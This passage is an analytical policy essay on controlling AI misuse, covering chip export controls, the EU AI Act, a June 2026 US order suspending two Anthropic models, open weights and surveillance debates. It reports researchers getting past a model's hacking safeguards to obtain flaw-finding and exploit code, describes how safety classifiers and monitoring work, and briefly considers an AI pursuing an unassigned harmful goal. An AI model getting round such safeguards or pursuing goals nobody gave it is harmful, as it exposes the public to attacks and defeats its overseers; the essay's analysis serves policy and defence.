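Policy towards China loosened and then partly tightened. In January 2026 the bureau stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, and began judging each application on its merits (Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026)). The H200 computes about three times as fast as the A100, which the 2022 rule had blocked. Exporters must certify that a sale will not delay orders from American customers. The bureau kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' sites outside China (Federal Register (2026)), so a Chinese company might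 get a licence for a data centre in Shanghai but would probably be refused one for a data centre in Malaysia.

A company in Shanghai can also rent time on chips in a data centre abroad instead of importing them. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for controlled chips if a data centre uses them to provide "significant" computing to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for buyers with American headquarters.

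Officials chose those five countries because they thought buyers there were more likely to pass chips on. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports that some chips from $12 billion of deals between Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed may have gone to China. Data centres must now investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. The government began by watching a few chip companies and their shipments, and now also relies on data centres around the world to screen customers.

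Chinese companies have built strong models despite these controls. The controls may well have slowed them, but nobody can observe what the companies would have built with unrestricted access to chips.

### Duties on the largest developers

The European Union regulates developers through its AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The strictest duties fall on models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model does so if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate is six operations for each parameter (one of the trained numbers) and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would therefore take

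6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations,

which is just over the line.

The developer of such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the serious risks it finds. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A developer that publishes the model's weights is exempt from some of the Act's paperwork, but not from these duties.

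A computing threshold is easy to check, but it becomes less accurate as developers learn to build more capable models with the same computing. The European Commission can change the threshold or classify a smaller model as a systemic risk. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. These powers are too new to have produced much evidence about their effects.

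The United States has no comparable law, but on 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary arrangement. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, security agencies first build a secret test of how well models can hack, and a developer may then ask whether its unreleased model is capable enough to qualify. The developer can give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before release.

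The order says that it creates no compulsory licence. The legal website Just Security argues that the order could not have created one without a statute to support it. Yet within a month the government was influencing who could use new models. On 26 June OpenAI said it would release its GPT-5.6 models first to a small group whose members the government had vetted. The company added that it did not think this should become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

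The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary in name only. That seems fair, because by then developers had seen what the government could do to a company that disagreed with it.

### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners, to use in defending computer systems.

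Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. A report of their findings reached the government.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, including foreigners living in the United States without permanent residence and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

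The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. It could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the two sides' very different accounts of the danger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that the bypass could make a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which exposed minor, known flaws. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

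Anthropic later tested the bypass against other models, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable ones could find the same flaws and that all eight models it tried could write the same demonstration code. The eight included Anthropic's own small model, Haiku 4.5, and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. If the result is right, withdrawing Fable denied attackers very little that they could not get elsewhere. But the test covered only one reported bypass, and the government may also have worried about what the next one would make possible.

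### Is using a model an export?

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. Officials had used such notices before to stop particular chip sales to China. Applying one to people who type questions into a model required a chain of legal reasoning:

1. The model is controlled "technology", which the regulations define as information required to develop, produce or use certain items.
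2. Letting a person use the model over the internet releases that technology to them.
3. A release to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export", which the law treats like a shipment to that person's home country.

The third step is established law, but the first is doubtful because the letter did not say which items the models were required for. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), this would be the first time the Commerce Department had treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

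The second step has drawn the most criticism. A user sends a question and receives an answer, but never sees the weights. The bureau had told companies in opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to let the bureau regulate remote access, which suggests that its supporters thought the bureau lacked that power.

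The best reply to this objection is that a user can extract part of a model through its answers. In distillation, a rival developer asks a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train its own. But as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, an engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, the version that a computer runs, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner object code as a deemed export. If the chance of laborious reconstruction does not make sharing object code a deemed export, it is hard to see why it should make access to a chatbot one.

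As an alternative, Rozenshtein suggested that some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology, such as those that help someone build a cyber weapon. This avoids the argument about release, because a user certainly receives the answers. But the letter named two models, not a category of answers, and most answers have nothing to do with weapons.

The letter also relied on a regulation about military intelligence services in listed countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gave officials a factual reason to worry about those services, but says that using the regulation to restrict every foreigner was unprecedented. Three days after the order, Rozenshtein found the legal basis at least plausible on its face, but it looked weaker once Bloomberg had published the letter.

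The November rule on rented chips has a stronger legal basis because it attaches a condition to the physical chips that the data centre buys. It therefore does not depend on calling remote use an export.

### How access returned

On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent the Commerce Department twelve questions. They asked for the technical evidence and the conditions for lifting the order, and whether open-weight models that were still available had the same abilities (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

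Legion, an American legal-software company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June. It argued, among other things, that the department had exceeded its powers.

On 26 June the government let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to customers on 1 July. Legion dropped its case, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the case produced no ruling on whether access to a model counts as an export.

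Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable new models, quick notice of serious bypasses, and staff and computing for joint research. HSF Kramer noted that Anthropic had also revised its privacy policy to let it collect users' citizenship and nationality. That might allow the company to obey a future order aimed at foreigners without also cutting off Americans, but it would require knowing more about all its customers.

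### China's draft controls

China proposed its own export controls on 16 October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft lists 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface.

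The draft also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or research papers, and offers simpler licensing for future open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk reported in October that, until the government adopts a final list, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

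| Measure | What it covers | Foreigners using a hosted model | Models already public |
|---|---|---|---|
| US diffusion rule, January 2025 (repealed) | Chips and the weights of the largest models | Not covered | Exempt |
| US letter to Anthropic, June 2026 (withdrawn) | Two named models | Covered | Not addressed |
| Chinese draft, October 2026 | 23 listed technologies | Not covered | Exempt |

The exemption for public technology is realistic, but it means the draft does nothing about the strong models that Chinese companies have published so far. Simpler licensing could still give officials some influence over later ones. The exemption for hosted access is easier to defend as a safety measure, because the company hosting the model can still see what its foreign users do and stop them.

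### Checking users and their requests

Hosted services can combine identity checks, vetting and monitoring. Since 2025, OpenAI has required some business customers to verify their identity with a government document before using certain advanced models. This makes it easier to ban someone permanently, but it does not show what they intend to do.

Developers have therefore limited access to their models' strongest hacking abilities to organisations they have vetted. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model, and Anthropic restricted only the version with fewer safeguards. This is similar to selling a professional hacking tool only to known penetration testers. It gives defenders time to find and repair flaws, but may exclude small firms and independent researchers.

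For everyone else, Anthropic relies mostly on monitoring. Smaller AI systems called classifiers examine each conversation and block requests that look like dangerous hacking. The company set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a user who tricks them into allowing slightly more than intended still gets no dangerous help. It also keeps customers' data for 30 days so that staff can investigate attacks the classifiers missed. Some customers dislike this, and Anthropic admits that the policy has had drawbacks for the company.

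The new filter added in June made false alarms more common during ordinary programming. A false alarm is less disruptive here than on a 3D printer, where it stops the job, because the service passes the blocked request to an older model, Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. The programmer gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none. False alarms are more disruptive for security researchers, whose legitimate work is exactly what the classifiers are designed to detect.

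No developer can promise to stop every bypass, and Anthropic says that perfect resistance is probably impossible. It has proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, a common way to score bypasses on four points:

- how far the bypass takes a user beyond tools that are already available
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people can find it

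The June bypass would score very low on the first point if Anthropic's tests are right. If the government and the company had agreed on such a scale beforehand, they might still have disagreed about the score, but they would have been judging the bypass by the same criteria.

Little independent evidence shows how much misuse these checks prevent. Anthropic says that Commerce Department researchers tested Fable's safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. It also says that testers had spent thousands of hours without finding a universal bypass, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. These tests measure how hard it is to trick the service, not how many attackers borrow a vetted customer's account or use a different model.

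### Models that anyone can download

None of these checks applies to a copy of a model running on an attacker's own computer. The developer of an open-weight model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, but users can retrain it to comply. The developer's remaining option is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it.

Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and tried to limit the model's hacking skills. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks before training.

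| Model | Score on a hacking test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the filtering | 90.5 percent |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81 percent |
| Its predecessor | 33 percent |

Filtering took away 9.5 of the 57.5 points that the unfiltered model had gained over its predecessor, or about a sixth. It probably removed so little because hacking draws heavily on general programming and reasoning skills, which Moonshot wanted the model to have. Filtering might work better in a field that depends on rarer facts. Once the weights became public on 4 November, anyone with the omitted material and enough computing power could also try to train the model on it.

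Even so, Moonshot gave up some performance that it could have advertised. Regulators cannot count on every developer to do the same, and an attacker can choose the least filtered model.

Attackers are already using such models. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to hosted models. The resold access shows that people can also get around checks on users.

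The centre said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but used no new methods, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. Protecting the targets is therefore the most useful response for now, as it was with older hacking tools, but it may be less effective against models that can find unknown flaws on their own.

### Are model weights speech?

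If the US government tried to stop a developer from publishing model weights, it would face a First Amendment challenge. The challengers would cite *Bernstein* and *Junger*, the encryption cases in which judges treated source code as speech.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that those cases do not establish such a right. Unlike source code, weights are billions of numbers that even an expert cannot read, and people distribute them mainly so that computers can run them. That makes them similar to object code, which the appeals judges in *Bernstein* expressly declined to rule on. He also quotes Orin Kerr, another law professor, who criticized *Junger* with the bank-robbery comparison that the Third Circuit later made about printed-gun files.

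The Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla led a group that warned the government in 2024 that export controls on publishing model weights might violate the First Amendment and hinder scientific discussion. EFF, which represented Bernstein, applied the same principle to the June 2026 order. It argues that people need access to important software to speak and exchange ideas, and that export controls without clear standards are easy to abuse.

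Defenders of open weights can also point out that nobody can read a seismograph's raw output at a glance either, yet scientists publish it so that others can analyse it. Some researchers similarly study weights to learn how models work. Rozenshtein replies that most people do not use weights this way. The Third Circuit's test for code depends on how people use a file and what it communicates, so weights published alongside a research paper might have a better claim to First Amendment protection than the same weights offered as a product.

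Rozenshtein allows some exceptions. A person might publish weights as a protest, for instance, and a restriction that stopped people from using a model at all could violate the users' rights. In 2024 he thought the second case would be rare, because most people used hosted models and did not need the weights. That argument weakened in June 2026, when a single letter led a company to shut off two hosted models for everyone.

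## Which lessons carry over to AI

The June order to Anthropic was one of several attempts to find a workable control point for AI. Governments looked for similar control points with each of the older technologies, with mixed results.

| Technology | First control point | Later control points | Who is monitored | Measured effect | Main route of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | Information (research papers), then producers through export licences | Component (Clipper chip), companies holding keys, device makers | A few large software firms | Weaker products for years; effect on crime unknown | Foreign products and free software |
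| Drug precursors | Material, at wholesalers | Pharmacies, imports | Traders, then everyone buying cold medicine | Hospital admissions halved in 1995, then almost fully recovered; shop limits cut laboratories but not supply | Unregulated sources, then production in Mexico |
| Explosives precursors | Material, at sellers | Private buyers, online marketplaces | Private buyers and unusual orders | Less on public sale; effect on attacks unknown | Purchases that look ordinary |
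| Hacking tools | Use | Information (tool bans), exports, named sellers, servers | Suspects, spyware firms, hosting companies | Visible pirated copies of Cobalt Strike down 80 percent in two years | Other tools, and working from abroad |
| Gun kits | Component (finished frames) | Unfinished frames and kits; owners in some states | Kit sellers and their customers | Reported guns down about 11 percent in 2023, cause uncertain | Making the frame at home |
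| Printed guns | Information (design files) | Machine (printers), barrels | Publishers of files, printer makers | None yet | Existing copies of files, older printers |
| Consumer drones | Operator (registration) | Machine (Remote ID), jamming, foreign producers | Owners and operators | Compliance and effect on misuse unknown | Flying without a signal |
| DNA synthesis | Seller | Federally funded buyers, machine | Customers and their orders | 36 of 38 companies were willing to fill a disguised test order | Suppliers that do not screen |
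| AI models | Component (chips) | Developers, model access, users, rented computing | Chip buyers, developers, customers of hosted models | Little independent evidence | Downloaded models, resold accounts |

The clearest successes came from action against a few firms or servers, such as the ephedrine traders of 1995 and the servers running pirated Cobalt Strike. The table shows no similar gain from keeping records on every buyer or owner.

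The evidence is strongest for methamphetamine, which puts many people in hospital, and weakest for bombings and deliberate epidemics, which are rare. The best evidence is therefore about harms that a society can survive while it adjusts its rules.

### Training, hosting and downloading

A government's options for controlling AI depend on whether someone is training a leading model, using one over the internet or running a downloaded copy. These activities differ in nearly every property that mattered in the older cases.

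| Property | Training a leading model | Using a hosted model | Running a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it copy at no cost? | No | No, each answer uses the company's computers | Yes |
| Does it need a scarce physical input? | Yes, thousands of specialised chips | Yes, but the company supplies it | Often only a good computer or a rented one |
| How many firms supply it? | Few | Few, for the strongest models | Anyone with a copy can |
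| Do lawful and harmful uses look different? | Hardly at all | Sometimes | Nobody is watching |
| What is the installed base? | Chips already sold | None, because the company can change the model | Every copy already downloaded |
| Can police trace an offender? | Usually | Often, unless the account is borrowed | Rarely through the model |

Training a leading model is a little like making ephedrine, since few firms can do it, but training a model of a given quality gets much cheaper every year. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, express this as

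p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

where i is the money a developer spends, fₕ converts money into computing operations, and fₐ converts operations into performance, p. Better chips improve fₕ and better training methods improve fₐ, so the same money buys more performance each year.

The cost of training AI to recognise images has fallen quickly. The computing that a dollar buys doubled about every two years, while better methods halved the computing needed for a given accuracy every nine months. Together, those rates would cut costs about 3.6-fold a year, or 160-fold in four years. The actual cost of training a program to classify images with 93 percent accuracy fell 200-fold, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Language models also became cheaper to train. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. *Societal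 Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 29 organisations had by then trained 56 models with more computing than GPT-3.

These savings make any fixed computing threshold, such as the EU's 10²⁵ operations, less effective over time. If the computing needed for some ability halves every nine months, a model with that ability that once took 10²⁵ operations to train will take only about 6 × 10²³ three years later. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which argues that governments should be able to halt large training runs worldwide, acknowledges this problem and suggests that an expert panel keep revising the limit. Lowering the limit would keep the ability covered, but it would also subject smaller and smaller organisations to the rules, much as the American rules on cold medicine spread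 from wholesalers to every pharmacy.

Some specialised models never needed much computing power. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a thousandth as much as GPT-3. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar biological tools could help someone develop a weapon, so rules that cover only the largest models could miss them.

A hosted AI model is more like DNA synthesis than like guns or printers, because the company can check each request. It can also fix the model for every user at once, which sellers of guns or printers can't do with their products. But the company has no equivalent of the catalogue of dangerous genomes used to screen DNA orders, and a request to find a flaw in a program may look the same whether the user plans to fix the flaw or exploit it.

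Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, the closest precedent is PGP, and the best remaining option may be to control whatever else the user needs. Someone who wants to make a pathogen still has to get materials and equipment, which is why Pilz and colleagues suggest screening DNA orders even when the knowledge is widely available. A hacker may need only an internet connection, in which case governments have no similar chokepoint.

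### How good a control has to be

The more people who could misuse a technology, the better a control has to work. Let N be the number of potential misusers, a the chance that each one tries, and s the share of attempts that the control stops. Then:

expected successes = N × a × (1 − s)

If 10 potential misusers each have a 10 percent chance of trying, and a control stops 90 percent of attempts, the expected number of successes is 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1. If the attempts are independent, the chance that anyone succeeds is just under 10 percent.

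| Potential misusers | Expected attempts | Successes if the control stops 90 percent | Share it must stop to keep successes at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 90 percent |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 99 percent |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 99.9 percent |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 99.99 percent |

A control that was good enough for ten people, letting through an expected 0.1 attacks, lets through 100 when there are ten thousand. Getting back to 0.1 would require cutting leakage from 10 percent to 0.01 percent, and no control measured in the older cases came close to that.

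The formula leaves out a lot, and some of the omissions make it too pessimistic. No single control has to be sufficient on its own. Four independent barriers that each stop 90 percent of attempts would together stop 99.99 percent, because 0.1⁴ = 0.0001. A person planning a biological attack might have to get past a model's refusals, a DNA company's checks, the difficulty of laboratory work and the police. These barriers may not be independent, however, since someone skilled enough to pass one is probably better than average at passing the next.

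A dangerous buyer who is refused can also try another supplier. If each supplier has a 90 percent chance of refusing, the buyer has a better than even chance of finding a willing one within seven attempts, unless a supplier that refuses also reports the buyer.

*a* won't stay at 10 percent either. A cheaper technology takes less effort, so more people may act on a passing impulse, but many of the newcomers will be less determined than the first few. A visible control may also deter some of them before they try, an effect the formula leaves out.

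Safeguards can also fail all at once. If someone publishes a way around a model's safeguards, thousands of people can use it the same day. One control might let through a random tenth of 1,000 attempts each year, while another stops every attempt in nine years out of ten and none in the other. Both allow an average of 100 successes a year. For petty fraud, the two are about equally good. For a weapon that could kill millions in a single use, the second is far better, because it prevents disaster in nine years out of ten, while the first allows one almost every year.

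That difference in scale also means that a failure rate that is tolerable for gun controls may not be tolerable for controls on a mass-casualty weapon. Suppose 1,000 people each try to get a gun to kill someone, and a rule stops half of them. The rule saves 500 lives and is well worth having, even though 500 people still die. Now suppose 1,000 people each try to start an epidemic that would kill a million, and controls stop 999 of them. The one who succeeds kills 2,000 times as many people as the 500 shooters combined.

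Partial control still helps against an epidemic, because halving what gets past the controls halves the expected deaths. But when a gun rule fails, a government can amend it, as Congress repeatedly did with its ephedrine rules, and it may not get that chance after an epidemic.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a similar point in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) by imagining teams of five semi-skilled people working for a year. If such a team could build one crude nuclear device, he writes, most cities might still escape destruction. If it could make a disease that killed billions after a single release, he expects civilisation would probably collapse within a few years under today's level of policing.

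### Keeping dangerous models scarce

In 2025, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google head Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed keeping terrorists from getting AI models that could help them. The reasoning behind this kind of policy, as Toner describes it in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, is that advanced AI could make it much easier to attack a power grid or release a new pathogen, that enough people would try, and that a single success could be catastrophic.

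Under one plan for AI, governments would track advanced chips, developers would guard model weights against theft and release, and technical safeguards would make models less likely to help an attacker. The plan borrows from nuclear policy, which restricts enriched uranium because a nuclear bomb needs fissile material.

One argument for the plan is that a government can relax a restriction later, but nobody can take back published weights. Another is that defenders may not be able to keep up with attackers in biology. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model.

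Toner accepts the danger but thinks the plan would fail over any period longer than a couple of years. She asks the reader to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective.

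This objection depends on what the government is trying to control. Toner distinguishes the frontier, meaning the most capable models at any moment, from a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. Export controls on chips can limit how many organisations build computing clusters with hundreds of thousands of chips, but they can't stop somebody from putting eight chips in a basement. Eight chips may be enough for a dangerous capability that once required a frontier model.

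The older cases support her account of how controls spread, but the ephedrine shortage of 1995 shows that even a temporary restriction can be valuable. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how people use the time.

### Using the time before models spread

Toner calls the time between the first dangerous model and its widespread availability an "adaptation buffer". During that time, officials know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. She suggests helping power and water companies rework their security, building defensive tools with the best models, screening DNA orders and stockpiling protective equipment. AI companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of model weights, and researchers can do so by spotting dangerous capabilities earlier.

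Pilz and colleagues explain why there should be a buffer between the first appearance of a dangerous AI capability and its spread. When costs fall, an "access effect" lets smaller developers reach an existing level of performance, and a "performance effect" lets the largest developers go further with the same money. The largest developers therefore usually encounter new dangers first, and governments could require them to test for these dangers and share what they find. But their lead shrinks where extra performance stops being useful, and defenders may then have no better models than attackers.

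Bernardi and colleagues describe three kinds of preparation that can apply after a model has spread: avoiding harmful use, defending against it and remedying the damage. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into revealing passwords. The company can prepare without knowing which model the criminal will use. It can avoid some attacks by not publishing its staff's contact details, defend itself by limiting how much each employee can access, and reduce the damage by planting false documents among the real ones.

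The paper compares this to road safety. Britain reduced pedestrian deaths without banning cars, through speed limits, safety campaigns and people's own caution. But this took decades, and many people died in the meantime, so it is a better precedent for ordinary crime than for an epidemic.

Governments have used such intervals poorly, as the unfinished fertiliser rules and the FAA's five-year delay over a drone lookup tool show. Private groups have sometimes been much faster. The developers of DNA screening software repaired it within months, and hosting companies took down most of the reported Cobalt Strike servers within a week. A few months may be enough time to repair software but is very unlikely to be enough to pass a statute and set up an agency to administer it.

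Toner acknowledges that adaptation may fail. Defenders may not have enough time if AI progress creates several new threats within a few years, or if a new technique suddenly makes models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking.

### Strengthening the targets instead

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that governments should rely mainly on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. They worry about the powers governments would need to restrict AI.

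They judge how extraordinary an intervention is by whether it acts on expected rather than demonstrated harm, restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The order to Anthropic arguably did all three. They fear that a government trying to keep dangerous capabilities scarce would end up needing to license open-weight models, approve each release and perhaps restrict where researchers could travel.

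Kapoor and Narayanan's best example is automated tools for finding flaws in software. For years these tools have examined programs on a scale no human can match, and anyone can download them. They became mainly defensive because companies could use them on their own software with better access than any intruder had. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet fared worse, and that teenagers brought down large websites before defences improved.

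They also say that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. This is true of running a downloaded model, but training a leading one still takes scarce chips. They accept chip export controls as a modest measure, but argue that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. If so, the controls may affect who leads in AI much more than what an attacker can download.

The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* similarly predicts that AI policy will look more like cybersecurity or fraud prevention than nuclear control. This seems right for hacking. But banks accept some fraud because they can refund customers, whereas deaths from an epidemic can't be undone. Kapoor and Narayanan would answer that a biological attack requires many steps after an attacker gets advice from AI, and governments can act on those steps now, for instance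 by screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials.

Resilience is also hard to achieve in practice because it depends on thousands of hospitals, schools and small utilities doing unglamorous work, with money that legislatures have to provide. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government is bad at this, and they think that is one reason orders to a few AI companies look attractive.

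The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Toner finds that many people who call for nonproliferation, when pressed, want to delay open releases by a year or two to give defenders time. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that limiting access may help in the short run. The two sides still disagree about whether to keep tightening restrictions once a dangerous capability has become cheap.

### Whether cheap weapons require surveillance

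Bostrom considers what would happen if neither restrictions nor defences worked. He imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A government could not remove those materials from the economy. It could not keep the method secret, because other scientists would rediscover it, and punishment would not deter people willing to die. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the consequences.

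The remaining option is what he calls preventive policing, which means watching everyone closely enough to intervene before an attack. He describes a compulsory device, worn around the neck, with cameras and microphones whose recordings AI would analyse in real time. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person per year, or less than 1 percent of world output.

Bostrom does not recommend building it. He leaves open whether any such technology exists and whether the benefits of surveillance would outweigh its dangers, which include helping despots stay in power. He also mentions narrower measures for biology, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. He argues for thinking about surveillance early because a state might have only days to respond to a new discovery, which is too little time to build the system.

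The older cases are only limited evidence against the need for surveillance. Six kinds of technology became cheap without any government having to watch its whole population. Officials either controlled something else that users needed or accepted that some people would evade the controls. They could accept this because one unreadable message or one home-built pistol does limited harm. Bostrom is writing about technologies that could do too much harm for governments to accept any evasion. Of the six, only DNA synthesis comes close, and nobody has used it for an attack on that scale. The historical record is also biased, because a civilisation destroyed by a cheap weapon would leave nobody to study the case.

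The cases are more informative about what monitoring large numbers of people achieves, and the pharmacy logbooks are not encouraging. Bostrom's system would collect far more information than a logbook, but like the gun detector, it would have a problem with false alarms. He suggests that, after the loss of a few great cities, the public might accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If one person in a million were a plotter, a world of 8 billion people would have 8,000 plotters, and a system that caught them all could imprison 800,000 innocent people at that ratio. To stay within it, the system could wrongly flag no more than one person in 10,000.

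Some evidence supports the fear that monitoring grows without anyone planning a surveillance state. American controls on methamphetamine created records of ordinary shoppers, and after the June order Anthropic gave itself permission to collect its users' nationality. These are small steps compared with Bostrom's surveillance device, but governments took or prompted them even though no city had been destroyed.

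None of the older technologies could act on its own. A person had to find a gun shop that skipped the background check, or switch off a drone's Remote ID. Identity checks, licences and prison sentences work on people, who can fear getting caught. If an AI system pursued a harmful goal that nobody had given it, there might be no such person, and N in the leakage formula would be the number of running copies instead of the number of people.

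Toner says her argument does not cover the danger from machines more capable than people, because people have long experience of bad actors with better tools but none of such machines. Some controls might still help. A large AI system needs chips and electricity, so a data centre's operators could shut it down if someone noticed the problem in time and the system had no copies elsewhere. The history of drones and encryption gives no evidence of how likely a successful shutdown would be.

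### What comparisons can and cannot do

Most comparisons between AI and an older technology involve nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear case. Critics object that AI is a general-purpose technology made largely by private firms, that software is hard to inspect, and that no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even if the two technologies are not closely alike. It can supply concepts such as deterrence, show that some methods will not work, and make ambitious proposals seem worth discussing.

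There has been only one nuclear age, and it can't be rerun with different policies. Cheap technologies provide several cases, but most of the evidence is American and the cases influenced one another. For example, lawyers have used the same arguments about computer code for encryption, printed guns and model weights.

Nuclear and chemical treaties also address a different problem from laws on cheap technologies. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, studied five international security agreements and concluded that inspection powers were vital. The Biological Weapons Convention had none, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it. That lesson could apply to large data centres, which are few enough to inspect, but it offers little guidance on laptops.

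The choice of comparison can affect policy before anyone has examined the evidence. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* lists 55 analogies that people have used for AI, including a brain, a weapon and electricity. It describes a 2011 experiment in which people who read about crime as a "beast" favoured tougher policing more often than people who read about it as a "virus", though most people in both groups favoured it.

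According to *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), borrowed analogies have left governments switching between incompatible ways of regulating AI. They treat it as a product when discussing liability, as infrastructure when discussing safety, and as an intermediary when discussing online platforms. This may be less of a fault than the paper suggests, because a chip, a hosted service and a downloaded file need different rules. Applying a lesson about one of them to all three causes problems.

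A safer method is to borrow one mechanism at a time from a historical case. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues for transparency by citing oil and tobacco companies that misrepresented important data, but adds that it is not suggesting AI companies have the same motives. The lesson requires only that a company may know more about its product's risks than the public does.

Even a well-chosen precedent can mislead if the history is wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan attribute the end of the encryption controls to "a combination of court rulings and executive action". This omits foreign competition, which several participants remembered as the strongest pressure, at least against key escrow. If judges ended the controls, the main question for AI is whether courts will treat model weights as speech. The quality of the models that foreigners can get elsewhere matters more if the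 controls ended because of lost sales.
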